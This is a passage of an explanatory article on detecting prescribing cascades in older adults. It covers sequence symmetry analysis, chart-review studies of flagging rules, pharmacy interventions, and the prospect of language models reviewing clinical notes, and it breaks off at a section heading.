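Allowing only a short time between the two drugs would miss late reactions, such as the underactive thyroid that amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, can cause more than three years after a patient starts it. But allowing a longer time gives the patient's illnesses more time to change. Researchers who tested the method on 165 drug pairs found that 12 months worked best, according to Hendrix and colleagues. The method detected 61% of the pairs with a real link and correctly gave no signal for 93% of the pairs without one. Because it missed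 39% of the real links, the absence of a signal is weak evidence that a drug pair is safe. These figures count drug pairs rather than patients, so they don't show how many individual cascades the method would find.

Researchers also have to decide how broadly to define each drug. Pstrągowski and colleagues note that a single formulary, or list of available medicines, can contain about 20 NSAIDs and more than 40 blood-pressure drugs, which makes over 800 possible pairs for one cascade. Grouping drugs into classes gives larger samples but can hide a reaction that only one or two drugs in the class cause.

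### What the order of two drugs can't rule out

The design does not control for causes that change over time. For example, a man might start amlodipine for high blood pressure, then develop heart failure within the year and need a diuretic. He would be in the index-first group even though amlodipine did not contribute to his heart failure.

One illness can also lead to both drugs in a predictable order. Doctors usually try an NSAID for pain before an opioid, so many more people start the NSAID first. Similarly, a doctor may add a diuretic because amlodipine alone hasn't lowered a patient's blood pressure enough.

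Sometimes a third drug explains why one drug tends to follow another. Hallas and colleagues found that laxatives followed paracetamol much more often than they preceded it. The likely cause is an opioid that some patients start together with paracetamol, because opioids cause constipation.

Doctors' suspicions can distort the ratio too. If doctors wrongly believe that a drug causes depression, they will avoid giving it to patients who have been depressed. Fewer patients then start an antidepressant before the drug, which raises the ratio and makes the mistaken belief look correct.

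### Nine cascades in Ireland

*Prescribing Cascades Among Older Community-Dwelling Adults* (Doherty, Lund and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all nine ThinkCascades pairs. The study used prescriptions that Irish pharmacies dispensed to 533,464 people aged 65 or over between 2017 and 2020, under a public scheme that covers more than 60% of that age group. It used the 2017 records to rule out existing users, allowed up to 365 days between the two drugs, and left out anyone who received both for the first time on the same day.

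| Index drug, then marker drug | Share of index-drug starters who went on to the marker drug | Adjusted sequence ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium channel blocker, then diuretic | 2.6% | 1.93 (1.79 to 2.09) |
| Alpha-1 blocker, then vertigo drug | 3.0% | 1.63 (1.46 to 1.81) |
| SSRI or SNRI, then sleeping drug | 2.5% | 1.54 (1.40 to 1.69) |
| Antipsychotic, then Parkinson's drug | 0.4% | 1.20 (1.00 to 1.43) |
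| Benzodiazepine, then antipsychotic | 3.2% | 1.15 (1.08 to 1.21) |
| Bladder drug, then dementia drug | 0.5% | 1.29 (0.94 to 1.76) |
| Diuretic, then bladder drug | 0.6% | 0.81 (0.72 to 0.92) |
| Benzodiazepine, then dementia drug | 0.4% | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.75) |
| NSAID, then blood-pressure drug | 1.6% | 0.42 (0.40 to 0.44) |

The first five pairs gave positive signals. The antipsychotic signal was the weakest of these, and it disappeared when the researchers shortened the period for ruling out existing users. Two individual antipsychotics gave much stronger signals, with ratios of 2.90 for olanzapine and 3.95 for risperidone, though both estimates are imprecise. For bladder drugs followed by dementia drugs, only 161 people started both, which is too few to tell whether there is a signal.

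The calcium channel blocker result comes from 2,784 people who started both drugs, out of 66,903 who started a calcium channel blocker. The crude ratio was 1.74 and the expected ratio 0.90. The study counted every type of diuretic and had no record of why doctors prescribed them, so some were probably second-step treatment for high blood pressure. But the ratio was 2.23 for amlodipine and 1.63 for lercanidipine, a related drug with the same use that doctors generally expect to cause less swelling. Blood pressure treatment alone would not obviously explain that difference. The ratios for nifedipine, felodipine and verapamil were also above 1, but few people took those drugs and the intervals were too wide for the ratios to count as signals.

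The NSAID result is puzzling. In the New Jersey research that Rochon and Gurwitz cited in 1997, recent NSAID users had higher odds of starting a blood-pressure drug. In Ireland, after the correction for trends, starting the blood-pressure drug first was more than twice as common as the reverse. Doherty, Lund and colleagues suggest that doctors may know about this cascade and avoid it, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If doctors responded to raised blood pressure by stopping the NSAID, the excess of patients who started the NSAID first would disappear and the ratio would fall to about 1, not 0.42. If doctors withheld NSAIDs from people with high blood pressure, fewer patients would start an NSAID after a blood-pressure drug and the ratio would rise.

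Missing data on over-the-counter drugs may explain part of it. If a woman took over-the-counter ibuprofen for years, then started a blood-pressure drug, and only later was prescribed an NSAID, she would appear in the marker-first group.

A test with an unrelated drug also suggests that something is lowering the ratios. Doherty, Lund and colleagues repeated each analysis with levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as the marker drug. None of the index drugs should lead doctors to prescribe it, so the ratios should have been close to 1. After a calcium channel blocker, the ratio was 0.62 (interval 0.52 to 0.73). No index drug gave a false positive signal with levothyroxine, which makes the five positive results more credible. But because an unrelated drug can give a ratio of 0.62, a ratio below 1 is poor evidence that doctors are avoiding a cascade.

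The scheme's records also contain no diagnoses, so the researchers could not exclude people who had heart failure or insomnia before they started the index drug. The records omit private prescriptions too, and people who joined the scheme after 2017 could look like new users of drugs they had taken for years.

### Gabapentinoids and diuretics in Ontario

Another approach is to compare people who start a drug with people who don't. *Evidence of a gabapentinoid and diuretic prescribing cascade among older adults* (Read, Giannakeas and colleagues, 2021) did this for gabapentinoids, nerve-pain drugs that can cause swelling. The study followed 260,344 people in Ontario, aged 66 or over, with a new diagnosis of low back pain. In the week after the diagnosis, 7,867 of them started a gabapentinoid.

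Within 90 days, 2.0% of the people on a gabapentinoid had received a diuretic, compared with 1.3% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the hazard ratio was 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.70), meaning that gabapentinoid users started diuretics at 1.44 times the rate of non-users. The rate also rose with the dose, as expected if the drug is responsible.

Everyone in the study had the same new diagnosis, so back pain itself can't explain the difference. But doctors may have prescribed gabapentinoids to people who were already in worse health. The unadjusted ratio is 1.54 (2.0% divided by 1.3%), so the adjustment removed some of the gap, and traits that Read and colleagues did not measure could account for more of it.

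Sequence symmetry analysis has different weaknesses, so a result in the same direction is useful. *Which older adults are at highest risk of prescribing cascades?* covers 151,442 US veterans who started a gabapentinoid. In the six months afterward, 1,981 of them started a loop diuretic, compared with 1,599 in the six months before. The adjusted ratio was 1.23, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.34. The veterans were nearly all men and the study counted only loop diuretics, so its figure need not match Ontario's exactly.

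### How many prescriptions the index drug explains

The sequence counts can be used to estimate the share of the index-first group that the index drug explains. In the earlier example, 200 people started the index drug first and 100 started the marker drug first. If the index drug had no effect, we would expect 1.04 times as many index-first as marker-first people from prescribing trends alone, which is 104. The other 96 are the excess, and they make up 96 / 200, or 48%, of the index-first group. An adjusted sequence ratio of 1.93 therefore doesn't mean that 93% of the diuretics treated a side effect.

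The same steps work for any adjusted ratio R. The expected number of index-first people is the actual number divided by R, so the excess share is

1 − 1/R = (R − 1) / R

This formula also works for a cohort such as Ontario's, because a hazard ratio measures much the same thing as a sequence ratio. A sequence ratio estimates how many times higher the rate of starting the marker drug is after the index drug than without it. Applying the formula to each end of a confidence interval gives a range.

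| Cascade | Ratio | Excess share |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium channel blocker, then diuretic (Ireland) | 1.93 | 48% (44 to 52%) |
| Gabapentinoid, then diuretic (Ontario) | 1.44 | 31% (19 to 41%) |
| Gabapentinoid, then loop diuretic (US veterans) | 1.23 | 19% (12 to 25%) |
| Benzodiazepine, then antipsychotic (Ireland) | 1.15 | 13% (7 to 17%) |

The last row shows that a common sequence can be weak evidence of a cascade. Of the people in Ireland who started a benzodiazepine, 3.2% then started an antipsychotic, the highest figure for any of the nine pairs. But on this calculation, about seven in eight of those who started the antipsychotic would have done so without the benzodiazepine.

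The excess share also gives the proportion of all people starting the index drug who receive an extra prescription. In Ireland, 2.6% of people who started a calcium channel blocker went on to a diuretic, and 48% of 2.6% is about 1.25%, or one person in 80. Doherty, Lund and colleagues calculate one in 78 and call this the "number needed to harm". The name is misleading because the figure counts extra diuretic prescriptions. Some patients who receive one will come to no harm, and a few may have a good reason to take both drugs.

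These calculations assume that the marker-first group approximates what would have happened without the drug's effect. That assumption fails whenever disease progression or a shared illness makes one order more likely. For example, if a quarter of the Irish index-first group had received a diuretic as a planned second step in treating high blood pressure, and few people had taken the two drugs in the opposite order for that reason, planned treatment would account for about half of the excess.

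The excess share is also a net figure, so it leaves out people whose prescription the index drug merely brought forward. If amlodipine worsens the swelling of a woman with early heart failure, she may start a diuretic in March instead of September. She would have been in the index-first group either way, so she does not add to the excess. The index drug could therefore have influenced the prescriptions of more people than are counted in the excess share.

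The excess share comes from comparing the sizes of two groups, so even an accurate one can't show which patients had a cascade. In the example, the 96 extra people and the 104 expected ones all started the index drug and then the marker drug within a year, and their prescription dates don't distinguish the extra people from the expected ones. Mrs Allen, whose ankles swelled because of amlodipine, and Mrs Brown, who has early heart failure, would both be among the 200.

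Patient characteristics only weakly predict who will have a prescribing cascade. In the study of veterans, the odds of being in the gabapentinoid-first group were 1.39 times as high for those taking ten or more drugs as for those taking fewer than five. Veterans aged 85 or over had lower odds than those under 75. *Which older adults are at highest risk of prescribing cascades?* reports no strong predictors and recommends prevention for all patients instead of selected groups. To identify individual cases, someone has to read the records, as Doherty and colleagues did in their Dutch chart review.

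### Screening without a hypothesis

Researchers may find reactions that nobody has suspected, because the calculation is simple enough for a computer to repeat for thousands of drug pairs. The review *Assessment of Medication Safety Using Only Dispensing Data* found 31 studies that used sequence symmetry with a new prescription as the sign of a reaction. Nearly half of those from the five years before the review were done to find new hypotheses.

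Hallas and colleagues screened 18 years of Danish prescriptions and hospital diagnoses for 1.8 million people born in 1950 or earlier. They tested 186,758 combinations of a drug with either a second drug or a diagnosis, and found 43,575 signals. A conventional 5% significance test would produce at most about 9,300 signals by chance, so most of the 43,575 reflect real patterns in the data, though most of these patterns are probably not side effects.

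Hallas and colleagues ranked the signals by the difference in size between the two groups. The highest-ranking drug pair was an NSAID followed by an opioid, with 73,793 people receiving them in that order and 34,542 in the reverse order, a ratio of 2.14. The excess share formula would attribute 53% of those opioid prescriptions to the NSAID, but the obvious explanation is that the patients were still in pain. An opioid followed by a laxative came second, with a ratio of 2.34, and in this case the laxative was treating a true side effect. Because the ratios are so similar, only medical knowledge can distinguish the side effect from the continuing pain.

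Two of the researchers independently classified the top 200 drug pairs. The paper's detailed table lists 31 (16%) as known adverse reactions and 106 (53%) as having no clear explanation, but its abstract gives 24% and 47%. By either count, at least three quarters of the strongest signals were not known adverse reactions.

Filtering out obvious false signals can remove real ones too. Hallas and colleagues excluded pairs in which both drugs belonged to the same main group of the international drug classification, because doctors often prescribe such drugs one after the other for the same illness. As a result, the screen could not have detected the best-known cascade, from calcium channel blockers to diuretics, because both are in the cardiovascular group. The same rule would exclude five of the nine ThinkCascades pairs. The researchers also left out the correction for prescribing trends because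 it would have taken too much computing time.

A screen that starts from one drug class is easier to check than a broader one. In *Prescription cascades associated with acetylcholinesterase inhibitors use*, Newby, Bobba and colleagues (2026) studied 66,155 people in the UK who had started a cholinesterase inhibitor such as donepezil. They looked for other drugs that people started more often in the 180 days afterwards than in the 180 days before. They found 51 positive signals among 510 drug classes and, after reviewing the timing and the medical literature, judged 28 of these (55%) to be possible cascades. They also found 46 signals among 1,213 individual ingredients, and 22 of these (48%) passed the review.

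The signals for loperamide, a diarrhoea treatment (ratio 1.52), and cyclizine, an anti-nausea drug (2.10), were among the plausible ones, because cholinesterase inhibitors often upset the stomach and bowels. But some of the highest ratios were for water (8.47) and midazolam, a sedative (11.20). End-of-life care probably explains these, since British doctors often prescribe midazolam for dying patients, along with sterile water for injections. People with dementia may need such care some months after starting donepezil, while someone who is already dying is unlikely to start it.

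Newby and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, but they used stricter 99% confidence intervals, which would give only about three false positives by chance among the 510 classes. Most of the 23 rejected signals must therefore have had a cause other than chance, such as worsening dementia. To check the method, they also tested memantine, another dementia drug that doctors often add later. Its ratio was 7.18, far above that of most possible cascades, because adding it is a normal next step in treatment.

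The screen also found no signal for bladder drugs that block acetylcholine, although prescribing them after a cholinesterase inhibitor is a well-known cascade. Newby and colleagues suggest that doctors may now be aware of the problem, or that the records missed some cases. Specialists often start dementia drugs before they appear in a GP's records, so a reaction in the first weeks of treatment could come before the recorded start date.

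Researchers can follow up a signal by checking whether it grows with the dose. *Dose-dependent relationships in potential prescribing cascades* describes a Dutch test that calculates a separate adjusted ratio for each dose category. The test confirms a dose effect only if the ratio rises with the dose and the confidence intervals don't overlap. This standard is hard to meet because dividing patients by dose makes each group smaller and each interval wider. Researchers can also repeat the analysis in another population. Hallas and colleagues mention that a Danish signal linking epilepsy drugs to infections could not be reproduced in Taiwan.

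## Rules that read a patient's prescription history

A history rule applies the idea behind sequence symmetry analysis to one patient at a time. If the patient was prescribed an index drug and then its marker drug, and the dates fit, the rule flags the record for a pharmacist or doctor to read.

### One rule, step by step

Two community pharmacies in Amsterdam tried such a rule in 2022 and 2023, as described in *Pharmacy-led interventions to reverse and prevent prescribing cascades in primary care*. The researchers chose ten cascades, including swelling from drugs like amlodipine, followed by a loop diuretic, and cough from ACE inhibitors, followed by cough medicine. For each patient and each pair of drugs, the rule works like this:

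1. Find the date when the patient started the index drug (a) and the date when she started the marker drug (b). If b does not come after a, stop.
2. Look back 12 months from b. If she received the marker drug in that time, stop.
3. Count the time from a to b. If it is less than 7 days or more than 12 months, stop.
4. Work out when her supply of the index drug should have run out. If that was more than four months before b, stop.
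5. Check whether she still takes both drugs. If not, stop.
6. Flag her for the pharmacist.

The rule would flag the invented 78-year-old because she started furosemide about ten weeks after amlodipine, had not taken a diuretic before, and still takes both drugs. Similar rules for the other two pairs would flag her oxybutynin and donepezil if she started each within a year of the drug before it. But the first rule would flag both Mrs Allen and Mrs Brown if their dates matched, because it has no information about why their ankles swelled.

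### What each condition removes and loses

Each condition gets rid of some false alarms, and each also loses some true cascades.

| Condition | What it removes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The marker drug starts after the index drug | Marker drugs that can't be a response to the index drug | Patients who already took the marker drug and needed a higher dose after the reaction |
| No marker drug in the previous 12 months | Repeat prescriptions that look new | Patients who had a short course of the marker drug for some other reason |
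| At least 7 days between the drugs | Drugs that a doctor planned to start together | Reactions that begin within days and receive treatment at once |
| At most 12 months between the drugs | Many new illnesses unrelated to the index drug | Slow reactions |
| A gap of no more than four months in use of the index drug | Patients who stopped the index drug long before | Reactions that outlast the drug or that a doctor treats late |
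| Both drugs still taken | Episodes that have ended | Marker drugs that patients still take after stopping the index drug |

At the two pharmacies, 243 patients had received both drugs of a listed pair. Of these, 115 had taken the marker drug first, and another 64 failed the other timing conditions. That left 64 patients with a suspicious sequence, but 26 of them had stopped both drugs and 14 had stopped one. The rule flagged the remaining 24.

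The last condition makes sense for a pharmacist who wants to change a patient's current treatment, but it also excludes patients who have stopped amlodipine and still take the furosemide prescribed for the swelling. These patients may be the easiest to help, since the reason for the furosemide has probably gone. Doherty and colleagues cite a US study in which a considerable proportion of patients kept taking the marker drug after stopping the index drug. A separate rule could search for such patients.

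In a study of Dutch general practices, Doherty and colleagues tested how the number of flagged sequences changed when they no longer required continued use. Their main rule required the patient to be taking the index drug when the marker drug started, and it flagged 21 sequences. Without that requirement, the total rose to 43. Sequences involving calcium channel blockers and diuretics rose from 13 to 20. Those involving NSAIDs and blood-pressure drugs rose from none to seven, perhaps because many people take NSAIDs briefly and stop before a doctor treats their blood pressure. The reviewers read only the records behind the original 21, so nobody knows how many of the other 22 were true cascades.

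The right time limit depends on the reaction. Pstrągowski and colleagues describe US data in which most of the extra loop diuretic prescriptions came within four months of starting a calcium channel blocker, and *An examination of three prescribing cascades in a cohort of older adults* used a 180-day limit for a similar pair. A shorter limit would exclude some diuretics that doctors added later for high blood pressure. But in the Dutch practices, patients started diuretics 7 to 364 days after the calcium channel blocker, so even a one-year limit may have missed some cases. Doherty and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each cascade.

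### The Dutch general-practice study

Doherty and colleagues searched for all nine ThinkCascades pairs in a database from six Dutch practices with 35 general practitioners, then reviewed the records of the patients they flagged. They included patients aged 65 or over who were registered between 2011 and 2014 and followed their prescriptions until the end of 2021.

Their rule also left out patients who already had a diagnosis that might explain the marker drug, which the pharmacies could not easily have done. For a calcium channel blocker and a diuretic, for example, it excluded anyone with heart failure or earlier swelling.

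The study included 710 people who had newly started at least one index drug. Their average age was 76, and 70% had two or more long-term conditions. The rule flagged 21 sequences in 18 people. One person had three sequences and another had two. A person can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Cascade | New users of the index drug | Flagged | Confirmed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium channel blocker, then diuretic | 141 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
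| Benzodiazepine, then antipsychotic | 263 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Diuretic, then bladder drug | 215 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SSRI or SNRI, then sleeping drug | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Benzodiazepine, then dementia drug | 269 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-1 blocker, then vertigo drug | 84 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NSAID, then blood-pressure drug | 123 | 0 | – | – |
| Bladder drug, then dementia drug | 80 | 0 | – | – |
| Antipsychotic, then Parkinson's drug | 54 | 0 | – | – |

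A general practitioner and a pharmacist judged each case separately on a scale from "definitely no" to "definite yes", and they agreed on all 21. They confirmed six, a positive predictive value of 28.6%. The approximate 95% interval is wide, from 14% to 50%, because there were so few cases. If the three undecided cases were all true cascades, the predictive value would be 43%.

High blood pressure was the most common cause of false alarms, accounting for six of the 13 diuretics prescribed after a calcium channel blocker. The reviewers judged four of the six confirmed cascades to be unintentional and could not tell what the prescriber had intended in the other two.

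Both flagged sequences of a diuretic and a bladder drug proved to be cascades, although the Irish sequence analysis had found no sign of this cascade. The results are compatible because a few patients can go through a cascade even if more people overall start the two drugs in the opposite order.

### The Florida chart review

An earlier study found a much higher share of true cascades. Vouri, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the key prescription sequence symmetry analysis assumption*, used University of Florida health system records from 2011 to 2018 to study patients without heart failure who started an amlodipine-type calcium channel blocker and began a loop diuretic within 360 days before or after it. Of these patients, 26 started the diuretic first and 64 started the calcium channel blocker first.

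Clinical experts read the charts and concluded that 35 of the 64 (54.7%, approximate 95% interval 43 to 66%) had a prescribing cascade. The adjusted sequence ratio of 2.27 implies an excess share of 56%, so the population calculation and the chart review gave nearly the same result in this case.

Chance could account for part of the gap between the Florida and Dutch results, so they don't show that history rules work twice as well in Florida. The Dutch figure of 28.6% covers six different cascades. For calcium channel blockers and diuretics alone, the Dutch reviewers confirmed three of 13, or 23%, with an interval of roughly 8 to 50%, which overlaps with the Florida interval.

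The two rules also covered different drugs. The Dutch rule covered every diuretic, including the thiazides that doctors routinely add for high blood pressure, while the Florida rule covered only loop diuretics. If all six Dutch diuretic prescriptions for high blood pressure were thiazides (a guess), a rule limited to loop diuretics would have flagged at most seven patients. Three confirmed cases out of seven would be 43%.

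The patients and the evidence also differed. The Florida patients came from a university health system, and the Dutch patients came from general practice. The Dutch reviewers relied heavily on the diagnosis the doctor had attached to each prescription, which may have led them to reject some true cascades.

### When the doctor's mistake is in the record

Researchers use chart review as the standard for judging a rule, but charts can contain wrong diagnoses. If a doctor mistakes swelling caused by amlodipine for heart failure and prescribes furosemide under that diagnosis, reviewers who follow the Dutch method will reject a true cascade.

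This can't have happened every time, because the reviewers confirmed four unintentional cascades. A cascade is easier to confirm if the doctor enters only the symptom, such as "swollen ankles", rather than a disease. A reviewer could also look for later evidence, such as a normal heart scan, but only if someone ordered the scan.

The Dutch figures limit how large this error could be for calcium channel blockers. Of the 13 flagged patients, six received the diuretic for high blood pressure, three had confirmed cascades and one was undecided, which apparently leaves three with some other recorded reason. If those three reasons were all misdiagnoses and the undecided case was also a cascade, the true number of cascades would be seven of 13, or 54%. This is an extreme assumption, since some of those patients probably did have another illness, but a few wrong diagnoses would be enough to bring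 the Dutch figure up to Florida's.

Growdon and colleagues reviewed 200 veterans' records and found 120 plausible cases. The positive predictive value would have been 60% if they had counted all 120, but 2% if they had counted only the four in which a doctor suspected the gabapentinoid. They used neither count and said they could not confirm that any of the 120 was a cascade. Doctors had hardly ever tried a lower dose of the gabapentinoid, which might have settled the question.

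Reviewers can also be too willing to confirm a cascade. They know which two drugs they are supposed to connect, and swelling after a patient starts amlodipine is what they expect to see. But in the placebo-controlled trials of amlodipine, more than a third of the swelling among patients taking the drug had some other cause. The Dutch reviewers agreed on all 21 cases, but that doesn't show they were right, because two people who apply the same method to the same incomplete record will often make the same mistake.

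The Florida data allow a check that doesn't depend on any one chart. If the experts had correctly identified every cascade, the remaining patients should have been about equally likely to start either drug first. Vouri and colleagues removed the 35 confirmed cases. Of the remaining patients, 29 started the diuretic second and 26 started it first, for an adjusted ratio of 1.05. This is reassuring, but the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 1.78, and at the upper end about 13 of the 29 rejected cases would have been cascades.

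### How many alerts for 1,000 patients

A health service that wants to use a history rule needs to know how much work it would create. The table estimates this for 1,000 older people who start a calcium channel blocker. The estimate is illustrative because it combines figures from different countries.

The first column applies the Dutch results, in which the rule flagged 13 of 141 new users and reviewers confirmed three of them. The second column is for a rule that counts only loop diuretics. It uses a US estimate, cited by Pstrągowski and colleagues, that 2.3% of people aged 65 or over who start one of these drugs go through the cascade within a year, and it assumes that 54.7% of alerts are correct, as in Florida.

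| | Any diuretic | Loop diuretics only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 92 | 42 |
| Confirmed cascades | 21 | 23 |
| Other alerts | 71 | 19 |
| Alerts per confirmed cascade | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Time to follow up all alerts | 7 hours | 3.2 hours |

The time comes from the Amsterdam pharmacies, where following up 24 flagged patients took 110 minutes, or about 4.6 minutes each. It applies only if software has already done the searching.

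By these estimates, the rule limited to loop diuretics produces fewer than half the alerts and finds about as many cascades. But the 21 cascades in the first column are based on three Dutch patients, and the true number could be anywhere from about eight to 46. The loop-diuretic rule also misses every patient whose doctor treated the swelling with a thiazide.

The US estimate is also uncertain because sources describe it differently. Pstrągowski and colleagues say 1.4% of patients of all ages who started treatment went through the cascade. The Government of British Columbia (2021) says the 1.4% includes everyone who was later prescribed a loop diuretic for any reason. If the second description is right, 1,000 patients of all ages would generate only 14 alerts, about eight of them correct.

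Even 92 alerts per 1,000 new users is not many. The nine Dutch rules together flagged 21 sequences in about nine years, although only some of the practices' patients were in the study. Alert fatigue would be more likely if software ran rules for all 65 cascades on the PIPC list on top of its existing interaction checks. Doherty and colleagues also warn that doctors have little time for extra work. They cite a simulation in which a primary care doctor with 2,500 patients would need 26.7 hours a day to provide all the care that guidelines recommend.

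### What history rules miss

These estimates count only the cascades that a rule can find. A rule misses some cascades because they don't meet its conditions, and others because the record is incomplete.

- Someone has to list a pair before a rule can search for it. The ten Amsterdam pairs and the nine ThinkCascades pairs have only the calcium channel blocker cascade in common. Neither list includes a gabapentinoid followed by a diuretic, the pair that Growdon and colleagues studied. In the Netherlands, an expert panel judged 66 cascades potentially problematic, and prescription records gave a signal for 41 of them.
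- Over-the-counter drugs can hide either half of a cascade, such as the ibuprofen that raised a man's blood pressure or the syrup he bought for a cough caused by an ACE inhibitor.
- Other prescribers' drugs may be missing, and a rule can connect two drugs only if both are in the record it searches. Doherty and colleagues say that some outside prescriptions may never have reached their database.
- A higher dose doesn't count as a new drug. According to Health Canada figures that the Government of British Columbia cites, between 3% and 11% of patients on amlodipine have swelling as the dose goes from 5 to 10 mg. Suppose a woman takes 5 mg for two years without trouble, then moves to 10 mg and needs a diuretic a month later. The Amsterdam rule counts from her first prescription and does not flag her. Restarting the count at each dose increase would fix this.
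- Some reactions take longer than a year. The Amsterdam list includes thyroid hormone after amiodarone, but the 12-month limit would exclude patients whose thyroid becomes underactive later than that.
- Stopping a drug can cause a reaction too, which a rule that requires continued use will miss. The separate rule that Doherty and colleagues wrote for benzodiazepine withdrawal found one possible case among 262 people, but they did not review the record to see whether it was a true cascade.

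Obvious fixes, such as a longer list or time limit, would close many of these gaps, but each adds false alarms. A three-year limit for amiodarone would do little harm, because few other problems lead to a thyroid hormone prescription. The same limit for calcium channel blockers would flag many more patients who need a diuretic for high blood pressure or heart failure.

### Why researchers rarely measure sensitivity

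Doherty and colleagues could measure positive predictive value by reviewing the records of 18 people. To measure sensitivity, they would have needed to review the other 692 as well.

Reading a random sample of 100 of the 692 would have left the rule's sensitivity uncertain, even if the sample contained no cascades. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of cascades among the 692 could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 21 missed cases. Sensitivity would then be only 22%, given the six confirmed cases, but it could also be 100% if the rule had missed none. Missed cascades are rare in any one group of patients, so reviewers need a large sample to show that a rule misses few of them.

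Each unflagged record also takes more work to review. When a rule flags amlodipine and furosemide, the reviewer knows which two drugs to ask about. Without a flag, she has to consider whether any of the patient's drugs, including those bought without a prescription, might have led to another. If she can't decide, or if the doctor recorded the wrong diagnosis, the estimate of sensitivity will also be wrong.

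There is less pressure to do this work because missed cascades go unnoticed. A pharmacist who keeps getting pointless alerts will complain, but if the rule misses a cascade, the patient just keeps taking both drugs.

### What pharmacists and doctors did with the flags

The Amsterdam pharmacists settled 16 of the 24 flagged cases without calling the prescriber. In seven, the marker drug had nothing to do with a reaction. One patient, for example, had taken antibiotics for dental work. Another patient needed the diuretic for swelling caused by kidney disease. The pharmacists chose to monitor the other eight, mostly patients on ACE inhibitors who had received cough medicine or antibiotics. A single packet of cough medicine didn't seem to them enough reason to change a blood-pressure treatment, and they said they would rather look at patients who received the marker drug repeatedly.

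They discussed the remaining eight with the prescriber. Three patients changed treatment, and the prescribers wanted to monitor the other five.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Marker drug had another purpose | 8 |
| Pharmacist chose to monitor | 8 |
| Prescriber chose to monitor | 5 |
| Treatment changed | 3 |
| Total flagged | 24 |

More than half of the flagged patients were therefore monitored. The Amsterdam study did not follow them up, so it can't show whether waiting was wise, and the rule's positive predictive value remains very uncertain. It was 12.5% if only the three patients who changed treatment had a cascade, and 67% if all the monitored patients did too.

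The three cascades had lasted between three months and two years. Two patients with a cough switched from an ACE inhibitor to an angiotensin receptor blocker, which is much less likely to cause coughing. The third patient had swelling and switched from a calcium channel blocker to an ACE inhibitor. That removed the likely cause of the swelling, but ACE inhibitors are also index drugs on the pharmacies' list, so the patient now needed monitoring for a cough.

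The pharmacists said it was hard to act because they often had to ask why a doctor had prescribed a drug, and because they didn't know what to recommend for some cascades. Their training had covered cascades in general but included no explicit advice on how to change the treatment.

A researcher spent 270 minutes finding the 24 cases, and follow-up took another 110 minutes. Together, that is just over two hours for each changed treatment. The study estimated the labour cost at about €213 and the savings at €445, assuming that each cascade would otherwise have lasted another year. Software could do most of the searching, which could considerably reduce the work per patient.

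### Asking before there is a second drug

A history rule can't flag a patient until she has received the marker drug. The same two pharmacies also tried calling patients a month after they started an ACE inhibitor or a drug like amlodipine, and spoke to 37 of the 44 they tried to reach. The caller first asked how the patient was getting on with the medicine, then asked about particular side effects, such as a dry cough.

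Six patients had a symptom that could have led to a cascade, four with swelling and two with a cough. One had already told her prescriber and stopped the drug, and three had symptoms too mild to need any action. Of the two who changed treatment, one stopped amlodipine because her blood pressure was already well controlled. The other was the patient whose swelling continued on barnidipine and who received a diuretic anyway.

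The calls took about as long as the record search, 320 minutes in total, and led to one fewer change. But they found reactions that no search of prescriptions could, because nobody had yet prescribed anything to treat them. The calls also depended on asking the right questions. Pharmacy staff were uncomfortable asking about erectile dysfunction, a common reaction to blood-pressure drugs, so that question was left for the phone calls.

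### Would alerts change what doctors do?

No randomised trial seems to have tested alerts for prescribing cascades. In March 2026, Bryła and colleagues wrote that doctors and pharmacists still lacked practical tools to detect and manage cascades reliably. Doherty and colleagues suggest building lists of cascades into general practitioners' software, but add that similar approaches to inappropriate prescribing have not yet worked as well as hoped.

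The closest trial evidence is about drugs that older people should generally avoid. Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging EHR Notifications to Improve Deprescribing and Medication Safety for Older Adults* (2026) describes a trial that randomised primary care doctors to receive different prompts in the health record. Compared with usual care, one kind of prompt made doctors 40% more likely to reduce or stop such a drug (an absolute gain of 10.4 percentage points), and another made them 26% more likely (6.5 points).

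So a well-designed prompt can change prescribing, but doctors face a harder decision with a cascade alert. The drugs in that trial were already suspect, whereas amlodipine is usually a good choice and may be controlling the patient's blood pressure well. The doctor has to decide whether amlodipine caused the swelling and, if so, what to prescribe instead.

A pharmacist who can discuss the patient with the doctor may do better than an alert. Doherty and colleagues cite a Dutch project that placed clinical pharmacists inside general practices. Doctors carried out 83% of the pharmacists' recommendations, and 78% of the changes completely resolved the problem. The recommendations covered all kinds of medication problems, so the success rate for cascades could be lower. But a pharmacist in the practice can read the notes and ask why the doctor prescribed the diuretic, information the Amsterdam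 pharmacists said they lacked.

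## Language models as medication reviewers

A history rule would flag both Mrs Allen and Mrs Brown. The notes that doctors and nurses write after each visit often contain the information needed to distinguish Mrs Allen's cascade from Mrs Brown's heart failure. A language model can read those notes, so it might distinguish the two cases. There is very little direct evidence on whether it can, and most of what researchers know about language models as medication reviewers comes from studies of other prescribing problems.

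### What a model could find in the notes

Suppose Mrs Allen has taken 5 mg of amlodipine for two years. In March her doctor raises the dose to 10 mg. In April a nurse writes that Mrs Allen's shoes feel tight by the evening, and in May another doctor writes "ankle oedema, ?HF" and orders furosemide. Nobody enters a diagnosis code for swelling. The Amsterdam pharmacies' rule would miss her case because it doesn't count a higher dose as a new drug.

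A language model could recognise that tight shoes may be an early sign of swelling, that "?HF" means the doctor only suspects heart failure, and that both entries came after the dose increase. It could also find in Mrs Brown's notes that she wakes at night short of breath, a symptom that makes heart failure more likely.

A model could also flag a possible cascade that a rule's list leaves out, such as gabapentin followed by a diuretic, which is on neither the Amsterdam list nor ThinkCascades. But a model that flags every drug that could cause a symptom would produce as many unhelpful alerts as an interaction check.

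The model could send Mrs Allen's doctor questions instead of blocking the furosemide order, such as whether the swelling began after March and whether she could try 5 mg again first.

### What is missing from the notes

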